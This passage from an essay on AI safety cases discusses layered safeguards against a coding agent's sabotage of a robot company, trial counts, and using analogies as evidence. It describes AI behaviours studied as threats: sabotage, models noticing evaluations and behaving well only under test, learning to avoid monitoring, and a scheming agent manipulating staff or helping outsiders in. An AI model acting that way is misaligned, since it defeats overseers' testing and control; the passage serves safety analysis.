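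Dividing the claim between two safeguards reduces the testing needed if engineers can assume that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once in the three months, and harm follows only if the code checks miss it and the robot's physical limits also fail. If each safeguard independently fails less than one time in 200, the combined risk is below 1 in 40,000, and testing each claim takes only 600 trials without a failure. Without assuming independence, the engineers have to test the physical limits on harmful code that got past the checks. If the checks miss one attempt in 200, collecting 600 such cases takes 120,000 attempts.

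To do better, engineers need a reason to believe that the failures are independent. An analogy with the layers of a nuclear plant does not give them one, but a speed limit built into the robot's motor does, because no software can change it.

### Later models, and models that notice

Trial results apply to the system that engineers tested. Barrett and colleagues tie RobotCorp's claim to one version of the model, its surrounding software and its permissions. After any change, the agent may suggest code but cannot add it to the product until the company repeats the tests. That rule is sensible for an upgrade that has already arrived, but a company can't use it to predict whether contact tracing will still work on a model two generations ahead, which might notice the tracing and learn to avoid it.

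*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports a recent incident in which an AI system failed to behave as intended during AISI's own testing.

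Some models can also detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, according to evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, even 120,000 trials without misbehaviour show only how it behaves in tests. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by supplying the misbehaviour themselves, for example by writing harmful code, because whether the checks catch that code doesn't depend on what the agent suspects. However, engineers can plant only the attacks they have thought of.

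### Decisions that cannot wait

Developers may reply that they don't have time for these tests. Companies release new models every few months, and an attacker could plant a hidden instruction tomorrow. A company that refused every untested safeguard would leave its agents less protected than they could be.

The reply is good when a safeguard is cheap and easy to remove. Suppose the company thinks tracing has a 30% chance of working and, if it works, would prevent $1 million of expected losses a year. Tracing is then worth up to $300,000 a year, even before anyone has tested the epidemic model. The company should still try it on a small scale first, because suspending an agent halfway through a task can do damage.

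Urgency is a much worse reason for using an untested analogy to justify removing safeguards or taking on more risk. If the company cites the epidemic model when it removes the filters on incoming documents or gives the agents more sensitive records, and the model is wrong, its customers will be less safe than before. The same applies to releasing a more dangerous system because of the analogy. Someone may have to make such a decision before the evidence arrives, but the safety case should then list the analogy as an open assumption and not count it as evidence.

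When Barrett and colleagues could not justify letting the agent write RobotCorp's code, they turned to a smaller decision, whether the company should pay to develop the new checks and gather evidence about them. An untested analogy can reasonably support that decision, because the company can stop at any time and the money pays for testing the analogy.

They also used an analogy to look for dangers they had missed. A scheming AI resembles a disloyal employee in some ways, so they compared their safety case with British government guidance on insider threats. They found that they had not considered an agent that manipulates RobotCorp's staff. They had also set aside the possibility of an agent helping an outsider get into the company's systems. Engineers can investigate both dangers without deciding how far AI agents resemble disloyal employees. If the resemblance turns out to be poor, they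 will have lost only the time spent checking.
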